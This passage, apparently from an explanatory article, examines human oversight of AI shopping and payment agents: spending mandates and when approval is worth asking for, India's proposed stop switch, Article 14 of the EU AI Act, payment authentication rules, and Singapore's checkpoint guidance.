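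RBI's newer safeguards mostly leave existing mandates alone. Its proposed one-hour hold exempted them. Mithun MK explains in *RBI draft* that a November 2026 proposal would give customers a "Stop Switch" to block new mandates and any future payments they initiate, but existing recurring mandates would keep running. Comments are open until 14 December, and the proposed start date is 1 July 2027. Exempting existing mandates is reasonable for an electricity bill, but if an agent has discretion over what to buy, the switch would fail to block the payments the user most needs to stop.

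### When an agent offers to stop asking

The arrangements so far keep the same terms, but a mandate could widen as the agent builds a good record. Visa and OpenAI plan to let users set spending caps and approval thresholds, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI plugs Visa into ChatGPT so AI agents can shop and pay*. Jack Forestell, Visa's chief product and strategy officer, expects that after a user has approved a thousand purchases, the agent will ask, "Do you want me to just not check?"

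If a user approves 1,000 purchases in a row, the agent may be choosing well or the user may have stopped checking. Suppose one purchase in 100 is wrong. A user who notices half the mistakes would approve all 1,000 purchases only 0.7% of the time, while a user who notices 5% of the mistakes would do so 61% of the time.

In either case, the record justifies asking less often. With no refusals in 1,000 purchases, *p* × *q* is probably below 0.3%, at the 95% confidence level. Asking about a $20 purchase would then prevent at most 6 cents of expected loss. For a nonrefundable $600 flight the limit is $1.80, so a question that costs $1 might still be worthwhile.

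The record could justify letting the agent ask less often about groceries, but it doesn't justify raising the grocery spending cap, because that decision depends on *p* alone. If the user has been inattentive, the agent could still be wrong once in every 100 purchases, and a higher cap would make each mistake more expensive.

A good record also applies only to similar purchases by the same system. A thousand grocery orders are little evidence of how an agent chooses flights. Allouah and colleagues found that one model update substantially changed what an agent bought, so the user's wallet could restart the count after an update. It could also keep asking the user about one purchase in 50, chosen at random, to check whether the agent is still reliable.

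The wording of the offer also matters, because users would see it just when they are tired of approving things, and the agent's provider may earn more if they accept. A wallet could offer to stop asking about only one type of purchase, below a stated amount, for three months.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The law may require asking a person even when it otherwise wouldn't be worthwhile. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of systems the Act classifies as high-risk, such as AI that assesses people's creditworthiness or screens job applicants. An ordinary shopping agent usually wouldn't be high-risk under the Act.

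| Article 14 | What it requires | Would a mandate satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|
| Paragraph 1 | People can effectively oversee the system while it is in use | Not alone, because someone must also be able to follow and influence its work |
| Paragraph 2 | Oversight aims to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights | Only if the terms address those risks, which a spending cap doesn't |
| Paragraph 3 | Measures fit the risk, the system's autonomy and its context | Yes, as one measure among several |
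| Paragraph 4(a) | Overseers understand the system's abilities and limits and can detect anomalies | No, this needs training and monitoring |
| Paragraph 4(b) | Overseers stay aware of automation bias | No |
| Paragraph 4(c) | Overseers can interpret the output correctly | No |
| Paragraph 4(d) | Overseers can decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Partly, through step-ups and revocation, but not after an irreversible action |
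| Paragraph 4(e) | Overseers can intervene or bring the system to a safe halt | Only if revocation works quickly |
| Paragraph 5 | At least two competent people separately confirm a remote biometric identification before anyone acts on it | No |

Only paragraph 5 of Article 14 generally requires people to confirm individual results before anyone acts on them, with exceptions for some police and border uses. The rest of the article requires that people be able to intervene. As far as Article 14 is concerned, an employer could let an agent reject job applications under advance terms, but would still need trained staff who monitored the results and could reverse them.

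Having a person approve each rejection wouldn't automatically satisfy the article either. An employee who approves 300 rejections an hour may not understand the system's limits or its output. Green found this weakness in other oversight rules.

The Act originally applied these requirements to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring and recruitment, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A company therefore needs to check the amended timetable for its type of system.

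### Payment authentication in the EU and the UK

Payment law comes closer to requiring approval of each purchase. The EU and UK rules on strong customer authentication require two proofs of identity and also require that payers know the amount and the payee. The user who signs the flight mandate on Monday knows only that the price will be under $600 and that the payee will be one of two airlines.

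David Tilbury, a lawyer quoted in Pinsent Masons' *Agentic AI poses new challenges around online payments*, sees three ways to comply with the current rules. The agent could hold a token of an earlier authentication, as Freshfields also suggested. The user could authenticate once when signing up for the service, which would authorise the agent's later payments. Or the user could put chosen merchants on a list of trusted beneficiaries, whose payments need no further authentication.

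The trusted beneficiaries exemption is the clearest route for a weekly order from one supermarket, because the user has already named the payee. The exemption doesn't cap the amount, so the mandate should set a limit. This route doesn't help an agent that searches unfamiliar shops for the cheapest headphones. The other two routes are less certain, since current rules don't explicitly provide for such a token. Until regulators clarify this, an approval screen with the final price and seller is the safer way to comply, even if the user doesn't read it carefully.

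### Official guidance on checkpoints

Singapore's 2026 framework for agentic AI, as Davidovic and Tourpe summarise it, advises organisations to assess risks first, limit an agent's autonomy and its access to tools and data, and define significant checkpoints that require human approval. It also calls for technical controls throughout the agent's life and for informing and educating users. A mandate can set the limits, but a spending cap alone would not meet the advice on checkpoints. For that, the mandate must include step-ups, which send decisions back to a person.

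Davidovic and Tourpe themselves suggest human approval for high-risk or high-value payments, along with transaction thresholds, dashboards for supervisors and a way to override the agent. They mention "tiered human-in-the-loop models" but set no amounts for the tiers. A mandate that lets the agent pay small bills alone but has it send large ones to a person for approval would fit their approach.

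They also warn that approval can create risks. When a company coordinates many payments, a delay in one can leave it short of cash elsewhere or make a currency hedge less effective. In the rule for when to ask, *c* should include the cost of such delays, which could make it thousands of dollars instead of one.

Approval is also inadequate when many things go wrong at once. If 200 suspicious payments arrive together and a supervisor needs 30 seconds for each, reviewing them all takes 100 minutes. The supervisor may approve them in bulk instead. Davidovic and Tourpe recommend automatic safeguards that rely less on a person's immediate response, including kill switches that work in stages to contain a problem without shutting down the whole system. A mandate could, for example, halve the agent's spending limit after three suspicious payments and suspend the agent after ten, while the supervisor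 works through the queue.
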